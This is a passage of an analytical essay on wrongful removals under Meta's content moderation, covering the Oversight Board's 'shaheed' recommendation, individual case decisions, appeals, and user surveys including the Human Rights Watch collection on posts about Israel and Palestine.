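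US law gives Meta another reason to be strict, because it is a crime to knowingly provide material support, which can include services, to a group on the government's list of foreign terrorist organisations. But the US Supreme Court said in 2010 that the law does not cover advocacy independent of the group. Meta therefore has a strong legal reason to close an account run by Hamas, but a much weaker one to delete a resident's complaint about a road.

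Meta argued, on practical grounds, that even a person who reads the whole post often cannot tell what the user meant. A flat ban avoids that guess. The Board replied that ease of enforcement did not justify removing so much harmless speech. Reviewers can recognise a picture of a weapon fairly easily, so the Board's rule keeps some of the ban's simplicity. But its exceptions for reporting and discussion require judgements about context, and the Board acknowledged that this makes the rule harder to apply.

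A minority of the Board disagreed with the recommendation. Nobody had adequate data on how much violence the word contributed to or how many harmless posts the ban removed. Some members thought this uncertainty was a reason to keep the ban, and others preferred Meta's second option as a compromise. The majority gave more weight to the ban's known harm to speech than to the word's unmeasured contribution to violence. It also warned that the ban could be counterproductive, citing the UN Development Programme's view that exclusion and perceived injustice help drive people to extremism.

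### What Meta changed, and the effect

Meta tested the Board's three signals on a sample of real posts from the countries where the issue arises most. On 2 July 2024 it agreed to adopt them, saying they captured the most potentially harmful posts without restricting speech too much (Meta, *PAO on the treatment of the term “shaheed” (شهيد)*, 2024). It did not publish the test figures.

By October 2024 Meta had changed its guidance to reviewers, and it promised to update the public rules in 2025. In its report on the second half of 2025, Meta said it was still "finalizing" the update. The public policy still did not mention "shaheed" in late November 2026, so users could not learn from it that adding a picture of a weapon to an allowed post might make the post a violation.

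Meta's description of the new guidance is also ambiguous. The company says it removes posts that use the word outside social and political discourse "and if" they include one of the three signals. If both conditions must be met, the guidance matches the Board's rule. If either is enough, a private message of mourning that Meta does not count as political discourse would still be removed, even with none of the signals. Meta lists the Board's recommendation on reviewer guidance as fully implemented, which suggests that both conditions must be met.

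The only published measure of the effect comes from the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025). The Board's data team counted posts containing "shaheed" that had more than 50,000 views. It found 19.5% more such posts per day between October 2024 and April 2025 than between March and August 2024. The sample contained 31,498 posts, which implies a rise from about 72 a day to about 86.

Meta's *Expanding Free Expression Across Cultural and Civic Discourse* (2025) presents this increase as the impact of the new policy, but events could also explain it. Israel killed Sinwar in October 2024, the first month of the later period, and people may have written more about the dead. The count also includes uses that Meta had always allowed and leaves out posts with smaller audiences, the kind most people write. Comparing the word with another Arabic word for the dead that Meta had never restricted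 would help separate the effect of the policy from that of the news. Meta could show the policy's effect more directly by publishing how many posts it removed over the word before and after the change.

### From "praise" to "glorification"

While the Board was considering "shaheed", Meta rewrote the wider policy. In August 2023 it allowed more "social and political discourse" about listed groups, such as discussion of elections, peace agreements and human rights. In December it replaced the ban on "praise" with bans on "glorification" and "unclear references". Meta (2024) explained that people had criticised its definition of praise as too broad. It later reduced its three tiers of listed groups to two in its public explanation.

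The old definition included simply speaking positively about a listed group, but glorification is narrower. Meta's *Dangerous organisations and individuals* defines it as justifying a group's violence or hatred, celebrating either as an achievement, or expressing a wish to join the group or be an attacker. One of Meta's examples is "Hitler did nothing wrong". Praising a listed group for running a good school would not count as glorification.

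However, Meta may still remove "unclear or contextless references" to groups in the top tier, including positive references that do not glorify violence. Much of the old ban on praise therefore remains for these groups, and Meta can still remove Gazans' posts for praising Hamas's work as a government. The Intercept (2023) reported doubts that "glorification" would be less ambiguous than "praise", but the broader rule on unclear references may affect users more than the definition of glorification.

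Meta requires people to make their intent clear and removes posts when it is not. This is hard on people writing to friends who already know the context. A mourner may post a photograph without a caption because everyone in town recognises the face, but a reviewer elsewhere sees only a picture of a listed man. The Board asked Meta to publish examples of unclear references, and Meta agreed in 2024, but the public policy still contained none in November 2026.

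### Why government lists have unequal effects

Meta's top tier is at least as extensive as the US government lists it draws on. Using these lists means the company does not have to decide for itself which armed groups are terrorists, but it also makes American foreign policy part of a worldwide speech rule. Meta will not consider delisting a group that is still on any of the three US lists, even if the group has given up violence. In 2022 Meta used its delisting process fewer than ten times.

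Meta's rules affect many Muslims more than most English speakers, although as written they apply equally to everyone. Many Muslims speak a language in which "shaheed" is an ordinary term of respect for the dead, whereas English speakers rarely call the victim of a car crash a martyr. Few English speakers live under a listed group, as Gazans have under Hamas. Meta also banned calling a listed white supremacist a "martyr" in English, and criminal groups made up the largest share of the names it added to its list in 2022.

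The old rule could remove far more harmless posts from one community than from another, even if reviewers applied it perfectly. Suppose two towns each produce 10,000 harmless posts a week. In the first, 2% of the posts mention a listed person and, by custom, 30% of those use "shaheed", so the rule would remove 60 posts a week. In the second, 0.1% mention a listed person and 1% of those use "martyr", so it would remove one post every ten weeks.

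BSR called this kind of unequal effect unintentional bias. The Integrity Institute's *Comment on Meta’s Approach to the Term “Shaheed”* similarly argues that bias in deciding whom to list carries over into how Meta treats the word. If Meta lists one side's armed groups but not comparable groups on the other side, people have to word posts about the first side's dead carefully but can honour the second side's dead freely.

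Outsiders cannot check how balanced the list is. Meta gave the Board its top-tier list, but says publishing it could endanger employees and help groups evade enforcement. Some groups have also sued after discovering they were on it. The Board suggested publishing only the number of names in each tier and how many Meta adds or removes each year. Meta declined, arguing that totals without the full list could mislead people. It also declined to publish how accurately it enforces the policy by language or region, though it had begun measuring accuracy for separate types of violation.

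## Individual removals of prayer, protest, satire and education

An Instagram user in Pakistan shared a photo of the bridal outfit they had worn to a pre-wedding event in June 2023. The caption was "alhamdulillah" ("praise be to God"), which many Muslims use to express gratitude. Meta removed the photo under its dangerous organisations policy, which also contained the ban on "shaheed", but here the mistake was in applying the rule rather than in its wording. According to the Oversight Board's *Praise be to God*, Meta later found that the post did not refer to any listed organisation or person, and restored it.

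We know what the user posted, which rule Meta cited and why the removal was wrong, but not why it happened, because the Board does not say whether software or a person removed the photo. A reviewer may have mistaken an unfamiliar phrase for a militant slogan, which would be cultural misreading. Or a classifier may have learned to associate Arabic religious phrases with terrorism because extremists also use them, which would be unintentional bias. The Board mentions that cultural misunderstandings and translation errors had caused problems in other cases, but it did not find that either caused this one.

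Bias is especially hard to establish from one case. Nobody posted the same photo with the caption "thank God", so we don't know whether Meta would have left it up.

### How the Oversight Board chooses its cases

Users sent the Oversight Board more than 180,000 appeals between October 2020 and early 2021. According to its *Announcement of Case*, the Board prioritizes cases that could affect many users, matter greatly to public debate or raise important questions about policy. Political speech and minority speech will therefore appear often in its decisions, even if Meta's mistakes affect all groups equally.

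Meta's figures for late 2025 imply about 570,000 wrongful removals a day, so the Board could probably find an example from almost any community. Its decisions can show that a type of mistake happens, and sometimes how, but not how often it happens or who it affects most.

In a standard decision, the Board questions Meta and publishes a long analysis. It issues a shorter summary decision when Meta reverses itself after the Board brings a case to its attention. Many summary decisions give the rule and Meta's reason for the reversal but leave out who or what removed the post. Most of the 2025 and 2026 decisions discussed below are summaries.

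The Oversight Board's decision *Alleged Audio Call to Rig Elections in Iraqi Kurdistan* concerns an audio clip, probably fake, that Meta had left up without a warning label. The Board's October 2026 statement on elections nevertheless lists the decision among its examples of improper removals.

### Posts that people or software misread

In November 2020, during mass protests by Indian farmers, a Facebook user shared a 17-minute interview from Global Punjab TV, a Punjabi-language outlet. In its caption, the outlet called the Rashtriya Swayamsevak Sangh (RSS), a Hindu nationalist organisation, "the new threat". The user added that the RSS was threatening to kill Sikhs, a religious minority in India. After another user reported the post for "terrorism", a human reviewer removed it under the dangerous organisations policy.

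Nobody named in the post was on Facebook's list, according to the Oversight Board's *Punjabi concern over the RSS in India*. The post criticised the RSS and praised only the farmers, so it would not have praised a listed group even if the RSS had been on the list.

Facebook could not tell the Board which words had led the reviewer to remove the post. It blamed the length of the video, the number of speakers and the complexity of the claims, and added that reviewers can't always watch a video to the end. Its internal guidance was not available in Punjabi. This suggests that the reviewer misread the post or had too little time to read it at all. Hostility towards Sikhs or critics of the government is possible, but the decision contains no evidence of it. The Board noted that Facebook's published figures made it difficult to check whether the policy affected India's religious minorities more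 than others.

The removal of a picture of a wampum belt is a clearer example of a mistake involving both software and people. Wampum belts are an Indigenous North American art form in which woven shells record stories and agreements. In August 2021 an artist posted a picture of a belt about the unmarked graves found that year at a former school for Indigenous children in Kamloops, Canada. The belt's title was "Kill the Indian/ Save the Man", a phrase from the US army officer who founded the first federal boarding school for Native American children. The artist wrote that the belt's "sole purpose is to bring awareness to this horrific story".

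The Oversight Board's *Wampum belt* describes how two classifiers selected the post for review. One analysed the content and identified it, with low confidence, as breaking the hate speech rule. The other predicted that the post might spread widely. Because widely shared hate speech can do more harm, the system sent the post to a reviewer in the Asia-Pacific region, who removed it. Meta's policy allowed people to quote hate speech to condemn it, and the company later agreed that this post did so.

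Meta could not explain the mistake, because its moderators do not record reasons for individual decisions. A reviewer on another continent may not have recognised the quotation, although Meta told the Board that a reviewer did not need to know the history because the artist had stated the purpose of the work. The guidance may also have contributed, because it told reviewers to lean towards removal when a user's intent was unclear and gave them little help in telling hate speech from a quotation that condemns it. The Board asked Meta to test whether a reviewer's location affects accuracy.

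Reviewers can also misread a post because Meta shows them only part of it. An Instagram user posted a poem urging readers to protest, split across eight images. The second image contained slurs for gay men and trans women. Meta's software sent that image to a moderator, who could not see the other seven, according to the Oversight Board's *Reclaimed Slurs Removal Shows Errors in Instagram Carousel Moderation*. The moderator removed it as hateful conduct, and the user received a strike.

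A reviewer from the poet's own community might not have helped, since they too would have seen only the one image. The fourth image also contained a slur, but it stayed up because the software did not detect the slur. Meta restored the second image after its policy experts looked at the whole post.

In October 2020, Instagram removed a breast cancer awareness post before any person had reviewed it. Meta's *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer* confirms that automated systems removed the post. The Oversight Board describes a pink picture, made for a Brazilian awareness campaign, with eight photographs of symptoms, five of which showed uncovered nipples. Meta's nudity policy expressly allowed this for breast cancer awareness, but the software detected the nipples and not the purpose of showing them. Because the policy restricts images of female nipples, such mistakes affect women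 more than men, even if nobody intends this.

The Board recommended that Meta get better at detecting text on images. It also asked the company to continuously audit a representative sample of automated removals, which could have revealed how common such errors were. In a later decision, the Board wrote that Meta had not addressed this request because the company had treated it as part of the recommendation about text.

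The problem persisted, and Meta's *Breast Cancer Awareness Content Bundle* (2025) covers fifteen more posts that Meta had removed under the nudity policy, including drawings of symptoms, photographs of mastectomy scars and nipple tattoos, and personal accounts of diagnosis and treatment. Better text detection would not protect a scar photograph that contains no text. Fifteen selected posts can't show whether the error had become rarer since 2020, which the audit would have measured.

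### Posts that the rules failed to protect

Abdullah Öcalan helped found the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), an armed group that the United States, the European Union and Turkey list as a terrorist organisation. Turkey has held him in an island prison since 1999. In January 2021 an Instagram user in the United States posted his picture and urged people to discuss ending his isolation. The user suggested hunger strikes, protests, legal action, newspaper articles, reading groups and memes. Software flagged the post, and a moderator removed it as a call to support Öcalan and the PKK.

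Facebook had written guidance in 2017 that allowed this kind of discussion, partly because of concern about Öcalan's imprisonment. It failed to transfer the guidance to a new review system in 2018 and noticed only three years later, while preparing its answer in this case, according to the Oversight Board's *Öcalan's isolation*. The company told the Board that it could not determine how many posts reviewers had removed in the meantime.

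The error was mainly in the rules that reviewers had to apply, because the guidance was missing. But the Board thought the post should have stayed up even without the exception, because asking people to discuss prison conditions does not support an armed group. The reviewers may therefore also have read "support" too broadly. The guidance was lost by accident, but its absence probably affected Kurdish users more than most, since they have more reason to discuss Öcalan.

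Facebook had never published the exception, so users could not point out that reviewers were ignoring it. Its classifiers may also have learned from posts that moderators had wrongly removed, in which case they would flag similar posts even after the guidance returned. The Board recommended checking the automated systems that enforce this policy and excluding such examples from their training data where necessary. Meta declined to do so.

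Meta and the Oversight Board disagreed about whether removing a post with an Iranian protest slogan was a mistake. A Facebook user had posted a caricature of Ali Khamenei, Iran's Supreme Leader at the time, with the words "marg bar Khamenei". The phrase literally means "death to Khamenei", but according to the Board, Iranians also use it to mean "down with Khamenei". Another user reported the post, and a moderator removed it under the rule against violence and incitement. Meta also barred the author from creating content for seven days and from taking part in groups for 30 days.

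When the Board selected the case, Meta still maintained that the post broke the rule. It restored the post anyway under its newsworthiness allowance, according to Arab News' *Meta’s Oversight Board tells company to allow ‘death to Khamenei’ posts* (2023). The allowance lets Meta leave up a rule-breaking post when the public interest is strong enough. The Board ruled that the post did not break the rule. The difference matters to other protesters because, under Meta's reading, moderators should keep removing the slogan unless someone grants each post an exception.

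Wording is the best explanation here, since Meta reached the same conclusion when it reviewed the case again. The Board asked Meta to publish its criteria for allowing rhetorical threats against heads of state, and to tell reviewers that the slogan was acceptable in the context of Iran's protests. Three years later, the Board issued summary decisions on four more posts with such rhetoric, meaning Meta had reversed its original decision on each. One was an Amharic comment that hoped for peace between Ethiopia and Eritrea and added that Eritrea's leader "should be eliminated" (Meta's *Rhetorical Threats Against Authorities* (2026)). This comment is harder to defend than the Iranian slogan, because it has no looser meaning like the slogan's "down with".

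A rule against slurs can also prevent journalists from reporting what politicians say. Before elections in Turkey, Meta removed posts by three media organisations that showed one politician calling another a "servant of the British". The Oversight Board found that the phrase was not hate speech under Meta's policies, and later found that "tugeges" should not have counted as a slur in Kenya. In the Turkish case, it also said that Meta should have treated the videos as reporting, and asked the company to publish an exception for reporting on slurs. Even a correct list of slurs needs such an exception, because voters have an interest in knowing when a candidate uses a slur.

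### Footage of war and repression

Videos of atrocities may break a platform's rules because of the same scenes that make them valuable as evidence. The Oversight Board's *Graphic Videos From Iran*, a summary decision from September 2026, covers two Instagram posts published after Iran's violent crackdown on protests that January. One showed severely injured and apparently dead people in a Tehran hospital. Its author, who identified as a journalist, called the footage evidence of state atrocities. The other showed footage from morgues in Mashhad, which its author shared to help people find the bodies of relatives. Both captions began with a content warning.

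Meta removed both videos under its policy on graphic violence. It later restored them for adults only, behind a warning screen, saying that the posts were meant to raise awareness and that the bodies were in bags in a medical setting. It is therefore unclear whether the same footage would have stayed up if it had been filmed in the street. A reviewer may have misread the setting, or the removals may have resulted from a problem the Board criticised in the Al-Shifa case, the conflict between a strict ban on visible organs and a policy meant to let people document abuses. The Board does not state whether a reviewer or software made the decision.

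YouTube had made similar mistakes on a much larger scale in 2017. Soon after introducing machine-learning software to find extremist videos, it removed thousands of videos, and some entire channels, that documented the war in Syria. Activists, journalists and monitoring groups had uploaded the videos. YouTube restored many of them after people complained.

A militant group and a human rights monitor may upload almost identical footage of an execution, one to celebrate it and the other to record a crime. Software that judges mainly by what appears on screen will confuse the two, which is the most likely cause of YouTube's removals in 2017. But no outside body like the Oversight Board existed then to question YouTube about each video, and less is known about these removals than about Meta's. Appeals are a poor safeguard for war footage, because the person who uploaded it may have died or lost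 access to the account.

### Mistakes with no clear cause

In August 2024 a Facebook user posted an altered version of the poster for the comedy film *Dumb and Dumber*. It showed Kamala Harris, then the Democratic candidate for US president, and her running mate, Tim Walz, grabbing each other's nipples through their clothes. Meta removed it under a bullying rule against "derogatory sexualized photoshop or drawings".

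The Oversight Board's *Derogatory Image of Candidates for U.S. Elections* calls the picture a commonplace piece of satire that anyone would recognise. Meta restored it because the company decided that pinching a nipple through clothing was not sexual activity under its rule, rather than because the picture was satire. A more sexual joke about the same candidates might therefore have stayed down, even if it was obviously satire.

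The picture may have been misread, or the rule may have been vague enough that a reviewer could reasonably apply it to the picture. The Board does not identify who or what removed it. The picture mocked Democrats, but the Board's decision does not compare it with similar pictures of Republicans, so the decision does not show whether political bias played a part.

A Brazilian post criticised people who describe older lesbian couples as spinsters or close friends, and two of its nine images used a slur for lesbians. The author, a lesbian, told the Board that women like her use the word to strip it of its negative meaning. Meta's *Post Honoring Lesbian Relationships* (2026) also describes the use as reclaimed and positive. The hateful conduct policy allows such use, so the wording of the rule probably wasn't the cause of the removal. The published accounts again do not show whether a reviewer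 missed the author's intent or a classifier flagged the word.

Several recent mistaken removals affected news and politics in the Horn of Africa. Meta's *Journalistic Video on Somalia's Future* (2025) concerns a news clip about an international conference. The clip included footage of leaders and flags of the armed group al-Shabaab, and Meta removed it under the dangerous organisations policy, then conceded the error. Meta also removed two posts under this policy in which the Oromo Liberation Front, an Ethiopian party, reported only that it had got its head office back.

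In another case, Meta removed posts about Somaliland's president, an official ceremony and a political conference as hateful conduct, and took down the Facebook page that had published them. Meta mentioned no attack on anyone when describing the posts, and it later restored both the posts and the page. Software or a reviewer could have reacted to a flag with the al-Shabaab clip, but it's hard to guess what triggered the removal of the Somaliland posts.

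These cases could reflect poor moderation of the region's languages or the Board's interest in the region. Meta would have to publish its error rates by language for anyone to find out which.

### How image matching repeated one mistake

Meta's matching software deleted the Colombian police cartoon because a reviewer had put it in the wrong image bank. By then the cartoon had only three views, and nobody had reported it. Meta can set a bank to scan old posts as well as new ones, which explains how the software found the cartoon 16 months after the user posted it.

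The Oversight Board verified with Meta how many copies the company had removed, but Meta barred the Board from publishing the figure, arguing that it did not accurately reflect the quality of its matching systems. The appeals allow only a rough illustration. In the European Union in early 2025, Facebook users appealed 16.8% of removals under the dangerous organisations policy. If Colombian users had appealed at that rate, 215 appeals would imply about 1,280 removals. Since 210 appeals succeeded, some 1,070 copies would have stayed down until Meta corrected the bank.

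Reviewers therefore decided 98% of the appeals correctly, but in this example they would have corrected only a sixth of the mistakes. Each successful appeal restored one post but left the image in the bank, where it could trigger further removals. Meta reversed the remaining removals and their strikes only after the Board selected the case.

The Board found that unclear rules did not cause the error, but its decision does not explain why anyone would associate a drawing of police violence with a criminal organisation. The same error could affect anyone who shared the drawing, and those people were probably critics of the police. A reviewer's careless decision can therefore affect a political group much more than the rest of the population, even if the reviewer had no view about the group's politics.

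Meta also had no measure of how accurate its image banks were for each policy. It audited individual banks and told the Board that it was developing a common measure. Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* reports early tests of a "hygiene sweep", which uses appeals to find patterns behind wrongful removals. The sweep will work best on images that many people share and appeal, and might miss a picture that circulates in a small community because it produces too few appeals.

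### Why ordinary appeals failed

Users normally have to appeal to Meta before they can go to the Board. The table shows what happened in six cases.

| Post | How Meta removed it | Appeal to Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Interview about the RSS | Reviewer, after a user report | No review, because of staff shortages in the pandemic |
| Öcalan's isolation | Software flagged it, reviewer removed it | Second reviewer agreed |
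| Wampum belt | Software flagged it, reviewer removed it | Second reviewer agreed |
| Police cartoon | Image matching | Rejected under a different rule |
| Iranian slogan | Reviewer, after a user report | Software closed it without review |
| Protest poem | Software flagged it, reviewer removed it | Second reviewer agreed |

Meta restored all six posts only after the Board had selected them. The same is true of the bridal photo, the picture of Harris and Walz, the breast cancer post from 2020 and both videos from Iran. The Board sees only failed appeals, because users whose appeals succeed have no reason to go to it, so these cases don't show that ordinary appeals always fail.

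The reversals show that most of these posts were easy enough for Meta to judge correctly. Except in the case of the Iranian slogan, Meta conceded each mistake when it looked again, usually without new information about the post. It restored the wampum belt picture within the same month, and the Punjabi post before the Board had assigned the case to a panel. Meta's ordinary process had not given these posts a competent second review.

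A second reviewer adds little protection if both reviewers tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose reviewers wrongly remove 10% of the harmless posts they see. If their mistakes are independent, a second reviewer will uphold only one wrongful removal in ten. If the mistakes come from missing guidance or from a screen that hides most of the post, the second reviewer will uphold nearly all of them. Both reviewers of the wampum belt post worked in the same region, and neither the guidance nor the post had changed between the two decisions. The Board asked Meta to study whether reviewers would be more accurate if they knew that a user had contested the first decision.

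Late corrections can also be of little use. Meta restored the picture but did not tell the wampum artist for more than a month. The user who had shared the Punjabi interview lost access to Facebook during the farmers' protests that the interview was about. The reviewer who caused the restriction did not know it would happen, because Facebook restricts accounts automatically, based on a user's earlier violations.

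Meta's High-Impact False Positive Override system selects removals that may be mistakes and queues them for another check, even without a successful appeal. In a case about a news report on the Taliban, the post entered the queue but nobody reviewed it. Meta told the Oversight Board that this was because of the number of Urdu-speaking reviewers available and the higher priority its software had given other posts. Meta restored the post in February 2022, after the Board had selected the user's appeal, and then cancelled the strikes against the page and its administrator. If Meta has too few reviewers in a language, its speakers may wait longer for corrections, even if Meta wrongly removes their posts no more often than other people's.

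## Surveys and collected complaints from users

The Oversight Board picks its cases, so they cannot show which groups lose posts most often. A survey can include both people who lost posts and people who didn't, so researchers can compare groups. In 2020 researchers at the University of Michigan found that conservative, transgender and Black Americans all reported more removals than others, but of different kinds. *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences* (Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues, 2021) describes two linked surveys, one on who had lost posts and one on what the posts contained.

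### Who reported removals

The first survey covered 909 US adults recruited through Prolific, which pays people to answer questionnaires. The researchers included extra transgender and non-binary people, other LGBTQ people, members of racial minorities and conservatives, so that each group would be large enough to analyse. They asked participants whether, in the past year, a social media site had taken down their content or account "for reasons you disagreed with".

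Overall, 29% of participants had lost content and 12% had lost an account. The figures were 46% and 19% among transgender participants, and 26% and 10% among cisgender participants (those who are neither transgender nor non-binary).

The researchers then used logistic regression to estimate how each characteristic changes the odds of a "yes" when the others stay the same. The odds are the chance of a "yes" divided by the chance of a "no". The table shows how many times higher the odds were for each group, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

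| Group | Compared with | Lost content | Lost an account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transgender | Not transgender | 3.22 (2.06–5.07) | 4.01 (2.14–7.55) |
| Conservative | Moderate | 1.77 (1.04–3.01) | 2.94 (1.48–5.94) |
| Very conservative | Moderate | 1.78 (0.73–4.16) | 1.83 (0.48–5.63) |
| Black | White | 1.43 (0.99–2.06) | 2.51 (1.51–4.17) |

Haimson and colleagues write in their summary that Black participants lost content and accounts more often, but only the difference in accounts was statistically significant. The interval for content includes 1, so it is compatible with no difference. The survey had 29 very conservative participants, too few to say much about them.

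The result for conservatives depends on the comparison group. The regression compared them with moderates, and 34% of conservatives had content removed, against 25% of moderates. But 30% of liberals had too, and a four-point gap is not statistically significant in groups of this size. Account removals differed more, affecting 21% of conservatives, 13% of liberals and 7% of people who called themselves very liberal.

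This survey is better evidence than an open call for stories because people didn't take part in order to complain about moderation, but it still doesn't measure wrongful removal. People who accepted a removal as fair answered "no", so a group that disputes more decisions will report more removals. Suppose half the people in each of two groups have lost a post. If 60% of those people in the first group and 90% in the second disagree with the decision, the survey will show rates of 30% and 45%.

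The regression also did not adjust for how much people post. If a platform wrongly removed one in every thousand posts, whoever wrote them, 26% of people who posted 300 times a year would lose at least one post, as would 45% of those who posted 600 times. Those rates are almost the same as the ones for cisgender and transgender participants, respectively. Transgender people often rely on online communities for support, so they may well post more than average, but the survey cannot show whether they do.

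### What the removed posts contained

For the second survey, Haimson and colleagues analysed answers from 207 conservative, transgender or Black people who had lost content or an account in the past year. Participants described in their own words what had been removed and why. Two researchers classified every answer, checking it against the site's rules where they could, and resolved each disagreement through discussion. The table shows what share of each group described each kind of removal. Some participants belonged to more than one group, including 20 who were both Black and conservative.

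| Removed content | Conservative (70) | Transgender (66) | Black (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political content | 24% | 23% | 21% |
| Clearly false claims | 20% | 3% | 3% |
| Posts about Covid-19 | 19% | 6% | 2% |
| Adult material that broke the rules | 14% | 5% | 11% |
| Posts removed as adult material but within the rules | 3% | 21% | 8% |
| Criticism of a dominant group, such as men or white people | 1% | 15% | 7% |
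| Posts about racism or racial justice | 1% | 6% | 11% |

The researchers tested which kinds of removal distinguished each group from the other participants. Conservatives were significantly more likely to describe removals of false claims, Covid posts, offensive posts and adult material that broke the rules. Transgender participants were more likely to describe removals of criticism of dominant groups and of posts wrongly treated as adult material, and Black participants were more likely to describe removals of posts about racism. The paper also lists hate speech as a distinguishing category for conservatives, because 7 of the 70 conservatives described it, but the regression for conservatives did not include it.

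One conservative participant said Facebook had removed a post expressing hatred of LGBT people and called the post "just truth". Facebook removed a transgender participant's link to an educational blog about genital surgery, although its rules allowed nudity in that context. Another said Tumblr had treated a post about being gay as adult content and removed it. A Black participant had a post removed that described atrocities by white supremacists and asked white people to confront racist relatives.

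Political content was the most commonly removed kind in all three groups, at nearly the same rate. The groups differed mainly in the other kinds of content they lost.

Haimson and colleagues conclude that sites usually removed conservatives' posts for breaking the rules, while the removed posts of transgender and Black users usually followed the rules or fell into a grey area. Their figures support a difference between the groups better than they support the word "usually". At most 31 of the 70 conservatives, fewer than half, described removed posts that contained false claims, rule-breaking adult material or hate speech. Twelve described removed posts that were offensive, but that category included posts that only the platform had considered offensive.

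Haimson and colleagues never saw the removed posts and had to trust participants' descriptions. They disclose that they are all politically liberal and that none of them is Black. This matters most for the posts they call grey areas. One transgender participant wrote "Men are trash" in a post about having been sexually assaulted, and the post was removed. The researchers consider such posts a grey area because an insult from a marginalised person does not carry the same power as an insult aimed at one. Someone who thinks a rule against insulting people by gender should protect men and women equally would call the removal correct. The two sides disagree about what the rule should be, so a more accurate classifier would not resolve the dispute.

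In 23% of cases where people had lost content, they thought another user, such as the moderator of a discussion group, had removed it rather than the company. A survey about Facebook's or Reddit's own moderation would have to leave out these cases.

### Other surveys

A 2021 survey by the Cato Institute, a US libertarian think tank, found that 35% of strong conservatives had had a post reported or removed, compared with 20% of strong liberals. The figures for account suspensions were 19% and 12%. Because the question about posts covered reports as well as removals, part of the gap on that question could reflect hostile reports that did not lead to removal.

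The two samples also differed. Haimson and colleagues had recruited many transgender people, who lost content more often and very few of whom were conservative. This raised the removal rate among liberals and narrowed the raw gap. In both surveys, conservatives reported more suspensions, which fits the difference Mosleh found in Twitter's suspensions after the 2020 election. Neither survey can separate political bias from differences in what people post.

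Surveys of marginalised users tend to support the other half of Haimson's result. The online newsletter Salty (2021) reported that disproportionate removals hindered marginalised people on sites such as Instagram, and that platforms sexualised their bodies and identities. Haimson and colleagues thank Salty's research group for commenting on their paper, so the two projects were not entirely separate.

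Haimson also worked on a later study of public comments to the Oversight Board, which had asked in 2022 for views on Instagram's removal of two transgender users' posts showing them shirtless. The consultation let the researchers hear directly from transgender users (Hindi 2024, *Study*). Like other volunteered complaints, their comments can show how such removals affect people but not how common the removals are.

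### The Human Rights Watch collection

Human Rights Watch (2023), an international advocacy group, gathered the largest collection of complaints about the moderation of posts on Israel and Palestine. In October 2023, soon after the Hamas attack and the start of Israel's bombardment of Gaza, it asked social media users to email evidence of censorship of any viewpoint on the conflict. It requested screenshots of the original post, any notice from the platform, the date and country, and the outcome of any appeal. People who said a platform was hiding their posts also had to send earlier view counts.

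By 28 November the group had received 1,285 reports. Its researchers read each post in context and excluded cases that lacked evidence, were unrelated to Israel or Palestine, or could amount to incitement to violence, discrimination or hostility. They also excluded posts whose context they could not establish. They accepted 1,050 cases from more than 60 countries. All but one involved peaceful support for Palestine. The exception was an Instagram post saying that there should be no ceasefire until all the hostages were home and Hamas was destroyed.

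The 1,050 cases included lost accounts and temporary blocks on commenting, following others or broadcasting live, as well as removed posts. Several hundred users complained of "shadow banning", in which a platform shows someone's posts to fewer people without telling them. Some had screenshots of a sudden fall in views, but many only suspected it. Some drops in views were due to an Instagram fault that reduced the audience for reshared posts. Meta said on 18 October that it had fixed the fault.

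Only 27 of the cases were in a language other than English, so the collection provides little evidence about the problems BSR had examined, Meta's Arabic classifiers and reviewers who misread Palestinian dialect. It does suggest that posts supporting Palestine were removed or restricted even in English, the language Meta's systems handle best.

Human Rights Watch judged posts by human rights standards, while Meta's own rules forbid some speech those standards protect. Meta could therefore have applied its rules correctly in a case that Human Rights Watch accepted. But in many cases, the rule Meta cited plainly did not fit the post. Meta cited its nudity policy when it removed several users' posts of the same photograph, which showed a dead father holding his dead daughter, both clothed. Facebook also removed, as bullying, a comment that asked how anyone could justify "the killing of babies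 and innocent civilians".

Platforms can also remove an inaccurate post under the wrong rule. One Instagram user wrote that Israel had bombed a hospital in Gaza City and killed over 500 people. Instagram removed the post as incitement to violence, although it did not call for violence. Human Rights Watch later concluded that the explosion probably came from a misfired rocket of the kind Palestinian armed groups use, so the user's claim was probably false.

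### Four proposed causes

Human Rights Watch proposed four causes of the removals: Meta's dangerous organisations policy, inconsistent use of exceptions for newsworthy material, apparent deference to governments, and heavy reliance on automation. Its cases support some of these better than others.

The evidence for the first cause is fairly direct, because users could show notices naming the policy. Hundreds of users had lost posts that mentioned Hamas neutrally. Instagram removed a Turkish broadcaster's report that, according to Gaza's health ministry, Israel had ordered a children's hospital to evacuate. Human Rights Watch presumed that this was because Hamas controlled the ministry. More than 100 screenshots showed that reshared news videos about hostages had been removed. After the attack, Meta had changed its policy to allow hostage footage shared to condemn the act or raise awareness,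 so a repost without a caption may not have qualified.

In discussing newsworthiness, Human Rights Watch contrasted the removal of pictures of dead Palestinians with Meta's decision to allow a Ukrainian government video of a charred body, behind a warning screen. The video is a single post that Meta chose as an example, so a fair comparison would also need to include the graphic posts from Ukraine that Meta removed.

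Automation probably played a large part in the removal of comments. One user said Instagram at first took hours to remove comments as spam, but by the next day removed them almost instantly. Meta cited its spam policy more often than any other across the collection, including for "Free Palestine", "Ceasefire Now" and "From the river to the sea". Human Rights Watch calls this an obvious misuse of the rule, but spam software may react to repetition as well as to words, and thousands of people posting the same slogan can look like an automated campaign. Dozens of people also found that Instagram marked their attempts to share Human Rights Watch's call for evidence as spam. A filter that reacts to repetition could explain this, but so could one that reacts to the subject.

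In over 300 cases, users provided evidence that they could not appeal because the appeal option was missing or the button did nothing. Others chose not to appeal, including one person who told the group that they did not want to get on Meta's "radar". None of these removals would appear in the company's appeal figures, so the figures could look better when the appeal system is working badly.

Meta told Human Rights Watch in December 2023 that its temporary wartime measures could end up "inadvertently limiting harmless or even helpful content", and that it might not be able to review everything during busy periods. But in a statement carried by the US broadcaster KTVZ, the company denied deliberately suppressing any particular voice and said it was misleading to present 1,000 examples, out of an enormous number of posts about the war, as proof of systemic censorship.

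### Can the cases show unequal treatment?

Other critics went further than Meta. The Israeli financial newspaper Calcalist argues in *Human Rights Watch report accusing Meta of censoring pro-Palestinian posts* that the way Human Rights Watch collected its evidence undermines its conclusions.

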